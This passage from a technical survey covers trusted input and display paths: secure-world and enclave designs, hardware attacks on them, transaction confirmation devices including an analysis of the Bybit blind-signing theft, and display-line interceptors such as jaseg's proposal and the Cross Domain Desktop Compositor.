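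So that the user can recognize the real banking program, it displays a secret the two agreed on earlier, such as a phrase, which a fake program would not know. This needs no extra hardware, but the user has to notice when the phrase is missing, which is no easier than noticing that the lamp on the 1992 device is off.

At the time, developers needed a licence from Intel to run an enclave with full protection. Without one, they could run only debug enclaves, which the operating system can read. Weiser and Werner worked around this by having the hypervisor block the debugging instructions. They describe the architecture in detail but report no measurements of a working prototype.

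### TrustZone: a signal on the bus

ARM processors, which most phones use, give trusted software more direct access to devices. Their TrustZone feature divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world with its own small kernel, drivers and programs. Every request on the chip's internal bus carries a signal that marks it as secure or normal. A controller in front of a device such as the touchscreen can reject all normal requests, and the device's interrupts can go straight to the secure world.

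A phone can therefore switch its touchscreen to the secure world, draw a PIN prompt, read the taps and switch back, without Android ever having access to the digits. Weiser and Werner regard this as a significant advantage over SGX. They note as a drawback that the hardware does not separate programs inside the secure world from each other, so the secure kernel has to.

Researchers have used the feature for more than PINs. *SeCloak* (2018) uses it to control a phone's peripherals. *VButton* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2018) addresses malware that presses buttons on the user's behalf. Even if an attacker controls the phone's operating system, a manager on the phone can attest that a real person triggered an operation, such as a payment, and software on the server can verify this. The researchers ran *VButton* on a development board and an ordinary smartphone and reported negligible overhead.

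A bank cannot add such a program to its customers' phones on its own. *TruZ-Droid* (Ying and colleagues, 2018) explains that phone makers lock the secure world before they ship a phone, so nobody else can change its code. The lock is reasonable, since one faulty program in the secure world could endanger all the others. But because of the lock, a banking app normally takes the user's password through Android, and a compromised Android can steal the password or replace the recipient's account number.

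### What each design trusts

| Design | What has to work correctly on the user's side | Extra hardware | Who checks the path, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump in the Ether | Phone, keyboard, TPM, the host's kernel and the application | Phone | The phone checks the host; the user picks the application |
| Bumpy | Interposer, phone, processor, chipset, TPM and the isolated programs | Interposer and phone | The server checks an attestation; the user reads the website's name on the phone |
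| Zhou and colleagues | Processor, chipset, hypervisor, the trusted program and its drivers | Handheld verifier | The user, with the verifier |
| SGXIO | Processor, chipset, TPM, hypervisor, drivers and enclaves | None | The server checks an attestation; the user looks for a secret phrase |
| VButton | Processor and the software of the secure world | None | The server checks an attestation |

The trusted software is small, measured in lines of code. Bumpy's isolated programs come to 1,147 lines, plus 6,854 lines of libraries. The hypervisor that Weiser and Werner recommend, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers have proved mathematically that the code matches its specification, although they did the first proofs for ARM processors rather than Intel's.

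These figures somewhat understate how much the user must trust. Bumpy's interposer runs 489 lines of its own code on top of a complete Linux system, and its phone runs all of Symbian. McCune and colleagues reasonably call both artefacts of the prototype, but nobody had built the simpler versions. The count for seL4 leaves out the drivers, and none of the counts includes the processor, which must be sound for any of the five designs to work.

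### When the processor gives up its secrets

SGX gave attackers a reason to test that assumption. Weiser and Werner already knew of one leak. The operating system manages the enclave's memory in blocks called pages and can observe which page the enclave is using. If a keyboard driver ran different pages of code for different keys, the operating system could work out what the user typed from this alone. Both SGX and SGXIO exclude such side channels from their threat models and leave it to the programmer to avoid them.

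Later attacks did not depend on programming mistakes. When a program requests memory that it may not read, the processor can briefly compute with the data before it blocks the access. It then discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can recover the data by timing later accesses. In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck and colleagues used this flaw to extract the contents of enclaves and the keys with which SGX signs its attestations. In *Plundervolt* (2019), a hostile operating system uses a software control to lower the processor's voltage until calculations inside the enclave go wrong, and the wrong results can reveal a key.

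Both attacks need only software, so the opponent SGXIO is meant to defend against can carry them out. Intel responded to Foreshadow with microcode updates, which change the processor's internal instructions, and to Plundervolt with an update that disables the voltage control. These updates closed the known holes but left the owner dependent on the manufacturer, as with the Management Engine.

Three research projects in 2025, *Battering RAM*, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, attacked the memory bus by putting a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its socket, which requires physical access. Server processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to recover a key, and one who controls the addresses can return old ciphertext to the processor.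 The equipment cost about 50 dollars for Battering RAM and less than 1,000 dollars for the other two. WireTap recovered an SGX attestation key. TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5 memory and to the protected virtual machines of both Intel and AMD.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks of this kind. In 2017, Weiser and Werner had described SGX as also defending against physical attacks. The discrepancy is partly due to a design change. SGX in early laptops used counters that changed the ciphertext on every write, but this kept the protected memory very small. Intel dropped that protection from its server processors to make room for larger programs.

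SGXIO excludes physical attacks on the ground that anyone at the keyboard can impersonate the user. Stolen attestation keys weaken that argument, because an attacker can extract the key from their own machine and use it to sign false statements about software on someone else's computer. A bank that accepts any genuine processor's signature might then send the user's secret phrase to a counterfeit program, which could display it. To prevent this, the bank would have to know which processor belongs to which customer.

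### In the shops

Intel began to drop SGX from its desktop and laptop processors in 2021 but kept it in its server line, so new Intel PCs lack the feature that SGXIO requires. Ordinary PCs did get a form of protected output, Intel's Protected Audio Video Path, but it serves film companies by protecting films from the computer's owner. Weiser and Werner note that Intel's engineers also described a program that used it to collect a PIN safely. The path depends on the Management Engine, whose code outsiders cannot examine.

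Chip makers now sell trusted input and output mostly for data centres. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO link a protected virtual machine to a device such as a graphics accelerator, with no keyboard or person involved. As of 2026, no mainstream PC appears to let an ordinary application take control of the keyboard and screen from a hostile operating system.

Phones have made more progress, but only for narrow tasks that the maker chooses. Since 2018, Android has included an optional feature, Protected Confirmation, that lets the secure world show a short message and record the user's approval. Apple connects a physical button on its phones to a separate security processor. It says that not even the phone's kernel can fake the press that approves a payment, but it doesn't make the same claim about the amount shown on the screen.

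## 2008 to 2026: confirming a transaction on a second screen

A bank can safely carry out a payment requested from a compromised computer if it can tell that the customer agreed to that exact payment. A *confirmation device*, which is separate from the computer and has its own screen and buttons, provides evidence of that agreement. The customer enters the payment using the computer's ordinary keyboard and display. The device then shows the amount and the recipient, the customer presses a button to approve them, and the device signs exactly what it showed.

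*Hand-Held Computers Can Be Better Smart Cards* (Balfanz and Felten, 1999) explains why the separate screen matters. A smart card has no screen, so it signs whatever the computer sends. In the paper's example, a user writes "I support you" to the White House, but an infected mail program has the card sign "I conspired to kill you" instead.

A PalmPilot, a pocket computer of the time, replaced the card and was connected to a PC with a serial cable. The user typed the PIN on the PalmPilot, so the PC never received it. The PalmPilot could also decrypt an incoming email, show it on its own screen and return meaningless data to the PC. Signing an email took about 5 seconds with a 512-bit key and 25 seconds with a 1024-bit key.

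Balfanz and Felten called the general idea *splitting trust*. A small trusted device does the part that security depends on, and a powerful untrusted computer does the rest. In online shopping, the PC would show the catalogue, while the Pilot would hold the money and display the price and a description before paying. Even if the shop and the PC worked together, they could not take more than the user had confirmed.

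In the prototype, the mail program computed a hash of each outgoing message and sent the Pilot only the hash, so the Pilot could not display the text it was signing. Balfanz and Felten acknowledge that a malicious mail program could still forge email. They also warn that the Pilot did not separate its programs from each other, so a game on the same device might read the private key.

### ZTIC: a bank's display on a key ring

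By 2008, malware on customers' PCs could change payments after the customer had logged in. One-time login codes did not prevent this, because they show only that the customer is present, not what the customer is ordering. Koontz (2008), in *IBM Zurich Research Laboratory Internet Transaction Security on Your Key Chain*, reports a warning from MELANI, a Swiss government office for information security, that two-factor login gives no protection on an infected computer.

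IBM's laboratory in Zurich responded with the Zone Trusted Information Channel, or ZTIC, a USB device the size of a memory stick with a small display and two buttons. *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel* (Weigold, Baentsch and colleagues, 2008) presents a design in which the PC only relays data. The encrypted connection to the bank ends in the stick instead of the browser, and a small program on the PC routes the browser's traffic through the stick.

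In the system Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues describe, the customer fills in the bank's usual web form, and the browser sends the transfer through the stick. The stick scans the traffic for sensitive operations, holds back the transfer and shows its main details. It forwards the transfer only if the customer presses OK. Ordinary pages, such as an account statement, pass through without confirmation.

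The bank doesn't have to change its server to work with ZTIC, which removes an obstacle that had kept the 1992 mediator out of homes. But the stick has to find the payment in the bank's web traffic. This adds a parser to the TCB, and a transfer that the parser fails to recognise would go through unconfirmed. The bank also relies on the connection rather than a signature on each payment, so it has no signed order to show a court. For banks that want stronger proof, the stick can hold a smart card.

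### One payment, step by step

A hardware wallet is a confirmation device for cryptocurrency. It stores the private key that controls the owner's money and signs every payment. Suppose Anna wants to send 2 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, to Ben.

1. Anna enters Ben's address and the amount on the host. The host builds the transaction *m*, which contains the address, the amount, the fee limits and a serial number.
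2. The host sends *m* to the device.
3. The device decodes *m* and shows the amount and the address.
4. Anna compares the address with the one Ben gave her and presses the button.
5. The device computes the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, H(*m*)), where *k* is the private key and H is a hash function, and returns *s* to the host.
6. The host sends *m* and *s* to the network, whose computers check that the signature fits the transaction and comes from Anna's key.

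The device has to use the same copy of *m* for the display and the signature. Otherwise, the host could replace the transaction between steps 3 and 5.

| What a hostile host does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Replaces Ben's address before step 2 | The device shows the wrong address, and Anna can refuse |
| Replaces Ben's address after step 5 | H(*m*) changes, the signature no longer fits, and the network rejects the payment |
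| Sends the signed payment twice | The network rejects the second copy because its serial number has already appeared |
| Requests a signature while Anna is out | Nobody presses the button |
| Tries to copy the private key | The key never leaves the device |
| Hides the first payment and reports a failure | Anna may sign a second payment with a new serial number, and the host can then send both |
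| Gives Anna a false address for Ben at the start | Both screens show the same wrong address |

The device also handles the example from Dhar and colleagues in which the host hides a zero, so the user types another. The confirmation screen shows 1000, regardless of what the host displays.

The problems in the last two rows of the table remain, because the device cannot supply facts that Anna gets from elsewhere. If Ben's address reached her by email on the same host, malware could have replaced it. She needs a copy from another source, such as a printed invoice or a telephone call. To guard against paying twice, she should look up the first payment on another computer before she signs again.

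### Signing what nobody can read

The protocol works only if the device can turn *m* into words. A plain payment is easy to translate because it consists of an amount and an address. But Ethereum also runs *smart contracts*, programs stored on the network that hold and move money, and a transaction can call any function of any contract. The call consists of a short code for the function and a string of packed parameters. Unless the device has a description of what that contract's parameters mean, it can show only the raw string or its hash. Approving a transaction displayed this way is called *blind signing*.

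An earlier standard, EIP-712, gives each field in the data a name, so that a wallet can display "to", "value" and "operation" with their contents. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that if a field holds a complete call to another contract, the wallet still shows that inner call as raw data. Its main example is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

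### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a *cold wallet*, separate from the wallet it used for daily business. A smart contract from the company Safe held the money and released it only after at least three people had signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on Safe's website, then approved them in their own wallets.

Safe said in a statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) that the attackers first compromised the laptop of one of its developers and took over his sessions with Amazon's cloud service. They apparently replaced a script on Safe's website on 19 February 2025 at 15:29:25 UTC, according to forensic findings quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025). The new script took effect two days later, at 14:13:35 UTC, when Bybit made its next transaction from the cold wallet. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer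 machine* (2025) reports an interim finding by Sygnia, one of the security firms Bybit hired, that the malicious code was on all the computers used for signing.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) analyzed the script in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. When a signer was about to approve a transfer from Bybit's wallet, the script saved a copy and sent an altered transaction to be signed. After the signer approved it, the script restored the original transfer and attached the signature for the altered transaction. Rivas and colleagues infer that each signer's web page therefore showed the routine transfer Bybit intended. Safe's server should have detected that the signature did not match the transfer, and Safe appears to have added that check after the theft.

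What the hardware wallets showed is less certain. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed it by displaying the genuine and the altered request in MetaMask, a browser wallet. They also displayed the request on a Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet that supports EIP-712. The two versions differed in several fields but were so hard to read that a signer could easily confuse them. A device without EIP-712 support would have shown even less. Safeheron, a custody company with a competing product, says the Ledger device displayed only contract parameters in the final confirmation. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, admitted that he had not fully verified the transaction on his Ledger.

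The most important change was to the "operation" field, from 0 to 1. This turned an ordinary call to another contract into a *delegatecall*, which runs the other contract's code as if it were the wallet's own and lets that code change the wallet's stored data. The first storage slot in Bybit's wallet held the address of the program that controlled the wallet. The attackers' contract had a function named "transfer", like the standard function for sending tokens. Instead of sending tokens, it replaced the address in that slot with the address of the attackers' program, which then controlled the wallet.

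The attackers took 401,347 ether and other assets. Rivas and colleagues put the loss at more than 1.4 billion dollars. The FBI (2025) put it at about 1.5 billion and said North Korea was responsible.

A screen that decoded the inner call by its name alone would hardly have helped, because it would have shown a transfer of zero tokens, which looks harmless. Even the 1 in the operation field had a precedent, as Bybit had made a similar, genuine delegatecall on 14 January.

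Requiring three signatures did not help either, because all three signers relied on the same website. Multiple approvals protect against one dishonest or careless signer, but not against false information shown to all of them. The attackers needed only one script in a web page and did not have to break into the signers' operating systems or hardware wallets. This is the weakest kind of attacker that a confirmation device should stop.

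Bybit stressed that the investigators had found no intrusion into its own systems and that Safe's compromised infrastructure had deceived the signers. That is a fair account of the break-in, but a hardware wallet has its own screen so that signers can check a transaction even when other systems are compromised. As far as anyone knows, the wallets kept their keys secret and signed the data they received. The signers approved that data without understanding it, much as users of the 1999 prototype would have had to approve a hash.

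### A translation for every contract

In 2023, Ledger, a French maker of hardware wallets, introduced a project called Clear Signing, which became the standard ERC-7730. A contract's developer writes a file, called a descriptor, that specifies how wallets should display each function. The descriptor lists the contract's address, the code that identifies each function, a short description such as "Swap tokens", and a label and format for each parameter.

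Trail of Bits gives an example of an exchange between two currencies. The raw data contain these values:

- amount in: 500000000000000000
- minimum amount out: 800000000
- slippage in hundredths of a percent: 100
- deadline: 1715157000

Ether has 18 decimal places, so the first number means 500000000000000000 / 10¹⁸ = 0.5 ether. USDC, a currency tied to the dollar, has six decimal places, so the second means 800 USDC. The third is a 1% tolerance for price changes, and the last is a date and time written in seconds since 1970. The device can then show that the user is swapping 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC before 8:30 on 8 May 2024.

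Another sample transaction in the same article mistakenly lists the addresses of the two currencies in the wrong order for its amounts, an error that is nearly invisible in the hexadecimal digits. A device using the article's own descriptor would ask the user to approve sending up to 800 trillion USDC for a tiny fraction of one DAI, another dollar currency, and the user would need no technical training to refuse.

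The descriptor doesn't change the transaction, but it changes what the user believes the transaction does, so everyone who can influence the descriptor joins the TCB. A dishonest author could label the attacker's address "refund account". In 2025, Ledger's security team reviewed each submission. On 12 May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation took over the registry. Bruikman explains in *Clear Signing* (2026) that anyone can now contribute descriptors, independent reviewers attest to their accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. According to Unchained, a second standard, ERC-8176, provides the framework for those attestations.

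This spreads trust over more people, but users cannot easily tell whose judgement they are relying on when they read the screen. Catenaa reports that the ERC-7730 specification warns of "registry poisoning", in which somebody adds a misleading descriptor. An honest descriptor can also be incomplete. Trail of Bits points out that the same transfer function can behave differently in different contracts, for example by deducting a fee. Some contracts also let their owner replace the program, as the attackers did with Bybit's wallet, and an earlier description may then no longer apply.

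Readable signing could have helped Bybit, mainly by making the forged transaction look unusual. A descriptor applies to particular contract addresses, and the attackers' contract was new, so a device would probably have found no descriptor for the inner call. Signers who normally see "Send ether to Bybit's daily wallet" would then have seen a string of digits. This protection depends on signers rejecting every transaction they can't read, which is practical only once nearly every legitimate transaction has a descriptor.

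That was not yet the case in 2026. Before the standard, each service had to write its own app for the device. Trail of Bits counted fewer than 200 Ledger apps in June 2025, many of them simple wallets. Writing a descriptor takes much less work, and the contributors now include Ledger, Trezor and MetaMask. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum-Community beendet blindes Signieren* reported that Trezor planned to support the standard before 30 June 2026.

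Even on Ledger's devices, whether the user sees readable text depends on how they connect to the service. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* says that when the user connects through Ledger's own app, over a link called WalletConnect, readable text always appears for services with a descriptor. When the user connects another way, it appears only if the service has added Ledger's integration or the other wallet has an agreement with Ledger. Neither Ledger nor Bruikman says what share of transactions users can read.

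### Whether people compare

A readable screen helps only if the user reads it. Trail of Bits describes the full check for a complex transaction. The user verifies the data on the main computer, compares its hash with the one on the hardware wallet, and then checks the hash and the decoded data again on another computer. This takes several minutes. At three minutes each, someone who approves 20 transactions a day would spend an hour on checks.

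Trail of Bits writes that few users, if any, do this routinely. The firm audits such systems, so its judgement is plausible, but it cites no measurement. Balfanz and Felten, Baentsch and colleagues, and Bruikman don't report user tests either. A useful experiment would change the account number in some of the payments that people confirm, by one digit for some participants and entirely for others, and count how many of the altered payments they approve. Evidence on lights and borders can't replace this experiment, because noticing a light is a different task from comparing two long numbers.

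The signers in the Bybit case had every reason to be careful, but the comparison they needed to make was nearly impossible without technical knowledge. The case is therefore stronger evidence about unreadable data than about attention, and it is weak evidence of how many people would overlook a wrong name or amount in plain language.

Addresses remain hard to compare even on a good screen. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and many people look only at the beginning and the end. If Anna checks the first four digits and the last four, an attacker needs an address that matches Ben's in those eight digits. Finding one takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average, which an ordinary graphics card can easily make. Each further digit she compares multiplies that number by 16.

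### What the small device leaves out

Confirmation devices are attractive because they do little. ZTIC needs a processor, some memory, a small display and two buttons, and it doesn't handle the video signal between the computer and the monitor. It works with any computer that has a USB port, whereas a mediator on the display line has to match the video cable and signal of a particular machine.

Because these devices are so simple, they leave most of the user's work unprotected. The host still sees whom Anna pays and how much. She cannot write a private letter with two buttons, and she is unlikely to proofread a contract on a screen that fits only a few lines. Makers can add larger screens and more software, but users must then trust the added code too, and the devices become more expensive. The hardware maker Foundation sells a device, starting at $349, on which users can install a trial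 version of an Ethereum signer. As part of its protection, the signer displays a transaction's fingerprint for the user to verify, so the user must again compare long strings.

Rivas and colleagues suggest simplifying the transaction instead. Bybit mostly needed to send ether and tokens, so a contract that did only that, without delegatecall, would have been enough. The device could then have shown the currency, amount and recipient in plain text. They also recommend a service that checks every transaction against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients, before it is sent. The Bybit attackers collected the signatures and sent the transaction to the network themselves, so those rules would have had to be built into the wallet contract or made a condition for signing.

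## 2016: an interceptor on the display and keyboard lines

Reading and writing private letters takes a full screen and keyboard, so the mediator goes back on the display and keyboard cables, where the 1992 patent had put it. On 27 December 2016, at the 33rd Chaos Communication Congress, a German hacker conference, jaseg proposed such a mediator for laptops and called it an interceptor. He had block diagrams but no working device, and Hackaday called the plan "impossible at the moment". The same month, Australian researchers presented a working device for the same lines, the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, but it solves a different problem.

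The 1992 mediator needed a matching server and a serial cable for its encrypted data. The interceptor works with PGP, the email encryption standard that GPG implements, so a correspondent needs no special equipment. The device reads ciphertext from the image sent to the display and sends ciphertext to the host as keystrokes, so the host needs no extra port or driver.

### Why the boundary sits at the screen and the keys

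jaseg kept readable text to the screen and the keys, and the transcript by C3Subtitles records why he did not try to repair the parts in between. Engineers would have to reverse-engineer the Management Engine and the other closed firmware, repeat the work for every platform, and keep it up for years.

The display bus and the keyboard matrix are simpler and vary much less between machines. Even smartphones send pixels over a similar link and read their touchscreens over a simple serial bus, although a phone has little room or battery power for another device. Replacing the ThinkPad X230's disk with a smaller one would make enough room for the interceptor near both connections. On a desktop, the interceptor could be a box that the keyboard and monitor plug into. A USB keyboard on a laptop is harder to protect, because the interceptor would have to cover every USB port.

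### One encrypted email on its way to the screen

Suppose Ben sends Anna an encrypted email, and her laptop contains an interceptor.

1. Anna opens the email in her mail program. An add-on recognises the ciphertext, which PGP writes as lines of letters, digits and symbols, and converts it back to binary data.
2. The add-on draws the data as a bitmap in the message window. A marked header at the front gives the bitmap's width and height and an authentication code.
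3. The host sends the whole picture down the display line. In the interceptor, a pattern detector compares the incoming pixels with the marker.
4. When the detector finds the marker, it copies the bitmap's data into a buffer and notifies the *application processor*, which unpacks the data and extracts the encrypted message.
5. A separate *crypto processor* decrypts the message, perhaps with a key on a smart card. It may first need a passphrase, which Anna types into the interceptor.
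6. The renderer turns the decrypted text into pixels and stores them in a buffer of its own.
7. A switch replaces the bitmap with these pixels as the picture passes through, much like the 1992 overlay, and the panel shows Ben's text.

The host's copy of the picture contains only coloured noise where Anna reads the email. The bitmap can be small because each 24-bit pixel holds three bytes, so a message of 30,000 bytes fits into a square of 100 by 100 pixels. The host can spread longer messages over several frames, and Anna scrolls through the text with keys that control the renderer.

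The pixels have to arrive exactly as the add-on drew them. If the graphics driver scales the window or adjusts its colours, the ciphertext changes and decryption fails.

The authentication code keeps strangers from sending their own bitmaps to the interceptor, for instance in an image on a web page. It doesn't stop a hostile host, because the add-on that computes the code runs on that host. Decrypting the message also doesn't show who wrote it, since anyone can encrypt a text with Anna's public key. The interceptor therefore has to check Ben's signature as well, and jaseg includes verification among its tasks.

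### Three gigabits a second

A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels running at 60 frames a second needs 373 million bytes each second, or about 3 gigabits, and a new pixel arrives every 8 nanoseconds. A processor running at 1 GHz would have eight clock cycles to read each pixel, compare it with the marker and send it on, and any interruption would disturb the picture.

An FPGA can handle this with a chain of simple circuits that work simultaneously. While one circuit compares a pixel with the marker, the next forwards the previous pixel. The chain needs a clock of only about 124 MHz to process one pixel per cycle, or half that to process two.

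Ordinary pixels pass only through a converter that slows the serial signal down for the FPGA, the detector that checks it, a frame buffer that evens out the timing, the switch, which leaves it unchanged, and another converter that restores the original signal. No processor in the interceptor receives these pixels, so Anna's other work, such as an open bank statement, doesn't reach the interceptor's software. An attacker can therefore reach that software through the picture only with a marked bitmap.

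### The reply

To answer Ben, Anna puts the cursor in her mail program's text field and presses a key combination. Her keystrokes now go to the interceptor, which shows a simple text editor on the screen. When she finishes, she presses another combination, and the crypto processor encrypts the text.

The ciphertext goes to a *keyboard emulator*, a circuit that imitates a keyboard's switches. The laptop's embedded controller reads the emulator as it would a real keyboard, and the mail program receives the ciphertext as if Anna had typed it very quickly.

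The interceptor also needs Ben's public key. If the host supplies it, a hostile host can send the attacker's key under Ben's name. The 1992 patent's untrusted directory left the same gap. jaseg suggests that Anna sign Ben's key once with her own private key, which never leaves the interceptor. The interceptor can later check her signature and show her whose key it is about to use. Alternatively, it could store all the keys itself and let her choose Ben from a menu.

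An emulated keyboard could also type commands into the host, so jaseg wanted to limit when it could type. On the X230, the function key has its own wire, and a circuit could let the emulator type only while Anna holds that key down. If the host accepts 50 characters a second, she would have to hold it for 40 seconds to enter a ciphertext of 2,000 characters.

### What each part can read

The design divides the work so that an attacker who takes over one part does not automatically get the rest.

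| Part | What it handles | Readable text it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern detector | Every pixel from the host | Whatever the host shows openly |
| Application processor | Marked bitmaps, prompts and the text editor | Anna's reply, but not Ben's email |
| Crypto processor | Encryption and decryption | Both |
| Renderer | Conversion of text into pixels | Both |
| Keyboard emulator | Typing into the host | None from the encrypted emails |

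The application processor is the most exposed part because it interprets data that the host controls. jaseg therefore keeps decrypted emails away from it and connects the keyboard emulator only to the crypto processor. But his plan for replies puts the text editor on the application processor. An attacker who took over this processor with a malformed bitmap could change Anna's reply before encryption. If the same processor also passes on her choice of recipient, the attacker could have the reply encrypted with a different key. It would be safer to run the editor on a processor that never handles data from the host.

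### The difficulties jaseg named

The interceptor has to read PGP messages from an untrusted machine. These have many optional fields, and an error in handling one of them could give an attacker control. jaseg would build only the circuits the task needs, keep the program in memory that cannot change, and store code and data separately. He would also frequently reset everything except the keys, perhaps with every frame or every new message, so that an attacker would have to start again each time. Resets are harder to apply to the editor, because a half-written reply has to survive them.

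Displaying the text is another problem. A renderer for English needs little more than a table of letter shapes, but Arabic letters change shape with their neighbours, and a Hindi vowel sign can appear before the consonant it follows in speech. Software that renders all the world's scripts is therefore large, and in this design it receives every decrypted message.

The user can also type into the wrong machine. If Anna forgets the key combination, her letter goes to the host in readable form, and encrypting it later can't undo that. jaseg doubted that a sign on the screen would be enough, because people often don't look at the screen while they type a password.

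A listener asked how Anna would know that the text on the screen came from the interceptor. The simplest answer was to let the interceptor fill the whole screen and turn on a light in the laptop, such as the mute button's, which the host must not be able to control. jaseg also considered a border around the screen, red for the host and green for the interceptor. Inside the interceptor, the renderer could use one colour for the application processor's prompts and another for decrypted messages, so that one could not pass for the other.

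jaseg said that if an attacker takes over the whole interceptor, it is "game over", because the device has access to everything Anna types and sees. Adding it to the laptop also gives attackers another target, so it helps only if it stays much simpler than the host. When a listener asked about writing emails in Emacs, a powerful text editor, jaseg replied that the FPGA could run a complete Linux system but that this would bring back the problem. He would allow updates only after someone opens the case and sets a switch, so that software on the host cannot install them.

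jaseg considered a useful backdoor in the FPGA itself unlikely. The chip's maker does not know in advance which circuits a customer will put where, so it would be hard to design one that finds the right data. Hackaday's readers disagreed about this. Some thought the regular grid of logic blocks would make tampering easy to spot under a microscope. Others pointed out that manufacturers keep the format of the configuration data secret, and that the few chips with open tools are small.

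### Why not a second, smaller screen?

Another listener criticized the design's central choice, intercepting the picture, which he estimated would account for about 90 percent of the complexity. He said a builder could instead intercept only the keyboard, add a cheap display with four lines of 20 characters, and finish in a day or two.

jaseg answered that the work of intercepting a display lies mostly in tuning the electronics, and that this does not make the finished circuit complicated. He also thought that people would want a proper screen for serious email, and that a separate device with one would be just as complex and less convenient.

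He is right about letters, since a 2,000-character email would fill the small display 25 times. For a password or a payment, the listener's version is better because it leaves out the display line, the pattern detector and most of the renderer. The full interceptor is worth its complexity only to people who regularly read and write long private texts.

### The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor

In *The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray (2016) presented a device that combines the pictures of several physically separate computers, showing their individual windows on one desktop as if they belonged to one machine. An ordinary keyboard and monitor switch shows one computer at a time or places their desktops side by side. The device comes from the laboratory that developed Starlight and serves the same kind of user.

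The compositor has no secrets to decrypt. The secret computer still draws documents from the secret network and receives the user's typing. If that computer is hostile, it can read and change a document but can't send it through the compositor to the Internet computer. The interceptor would hide the text from the secret computer too.

A user could approximate the interceptor by connecting a simple offline computer to the compositor and using it only for encryption, but would then have to trust that whole computer.

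### How it combines the pictures

The compositor needs the positions of the windows, but its display cables carry only pixels. *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (Beaumont, 2018), a patent application, describes how each computer includes this information in its own picture. A small program lists the windows on the desktop and draws their positions, sizes and stacking order as coloured pixels in the top 40 lines of the screen, which other windows must not cover. Each packet of data has a header with its length and a checksum.

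The compositor in the patent has three DisplayPort inputs and a Xilinx Kintex-7 FPGA. The computers don't start their frames at the same time, so the FPGA stores the incoming frames in memory and reads them back in sync. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, writing and reading three video streams takes about 18 gigabits per second of memory bandwidth.

The FPGA then builds the output from top left to bottom right. For each computer, it checks whether the current position lies inside a window, on a window's border or outside all windows. If it lies outside, that computer's pixel counts as transparent. The FPGA outputs the first pixel that is not transparent in this order:

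1. the mouse cursor
2. the banner and buttons that the compositor draws
3. the computer that is now receiving input
4. the computer that received input before it, and so on

Suppose a secret document overlaps a public web page. While the user types in the document, the FPGA takes the pixels in the overlap from the secret computer. When the user clicks on the web page, the FPGA takes them from the public computer instead. Neither computer can access what the other shows, because only the compositor receives both pictures.

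The FPGA makes this decision for each pixel within one clock cycle. It can read the window positions and draw the matching borders within the same frame, at 60 frames a second. Beaumont and colleagues call the interface "intuitive and responsive".

### Labels that the computers cannot draw over

The compositor puts a border around every window, with a different colour for each computer. The border is three pixels wide in the patent's example. A banner across the top names the computer that is receiving input and covers the strip that contains the coded window positions. The case also has a lit button for each computer.

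The program that reports the windows can therefore be hostile. It can report a nonexistent window, but the compositor will still draw that computer's colour around it. The hostile computer can also paint a fake secret window with a red border inside its own window. The real border then surrounds the fake one, and the user has to know that only the outer border and the banner can be trusted.

Beaumont suggests turning everything outside the reported windows grey or leaving it out. Otherwise, a computer could draw a false window on its desktop background without reporting it, and no border would appear.

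### How it routes the keyboard and mouse

The user's keyboard and mouse plug into the compositor. Each computer is always connected to its own small chip that imitates a keyboard and mouse. The FPGA sends the user's input to only one of these chips, so the other computers receive nothing, as if the user had stopped typing. One-way components prevent the computers from sending data back through the keyboard and mouse connections, and others do the same on the display inputs.

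Clicking on another computer's window sends the input to that computer. The compositor tracks the mouse and draws the cursor itself, so no computer can show the cursor in a false place. It can also cut the keyboard's power during a switch to erase leftover characters, a problem that worried Starlight's testers.

The patent also describes copying text between computers, using the same trick jaseg proposed. Software on the first computer draws the copied text into the coded strip, and the compositor checks it against a security policy and then types it into the second computer. The untrusted software also reports that the user asked for the copy. Hostile software could report a request that nobody made, in which case the policy alone determines what leaks. DST Group's later factsheet, *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, lists on-screen review and a compulsory log of such transfers as next steps.

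### From pure hardware to verified software

According to the 2016 paper, as quoted by Computerworld, the compositor "does not rely on trusting any software or any commercial-off-the-shelf hardware". The claim about hardware is too strong for the device in the patent, because its FPGA is a commercial chip and the chip's manufacturer supplied ready-made circuits for the DisplayPort connections. A fault in either the chip or these circuits could mix up the pictures or the input.

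Trustworthy Systems, a research group, worked with the laboratory on a later version. Its page *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* explains that hardware still combines the pictures, but software on the seL4 kernel controls that hardware and directs the user's input. This lets an organisation change the rules for input without redesigning circuits. It also adds software to the TCB, and the researchers set out to prove mathematically that this software doesn't leak data between networks.

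It is not entirely clear how much of the compositor was verified. Issa, Murray and Ernst wrote in 2018 that proofs covered its design and software components. Trustworthy Systems says the proof methods are still in development, and in an undated factsheet DST Group plans only a feasibility study for verifying the code that enforces the security policy.

### Do users type into the right window?

The proofs assume that the user never types secret information while a public computer is receiving the input. *In Search of Perfect Users* (Issa, Murray and Ernst, 2018) tested this assumption with 21 university students. Each student watched a two-and-a-half-minute video about the compositor and its colours, then carried out 11 tasks with a public and a private computer. The private computer was logged in to a Facebook account made for the study.

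Two tasks could lead to a leak. A game on the public computer offered a login with the private Facebook account, which the students could skip. Later, they had to copy a private four-digit code into a text document. The public document was already open, so the safe choice took more effort.

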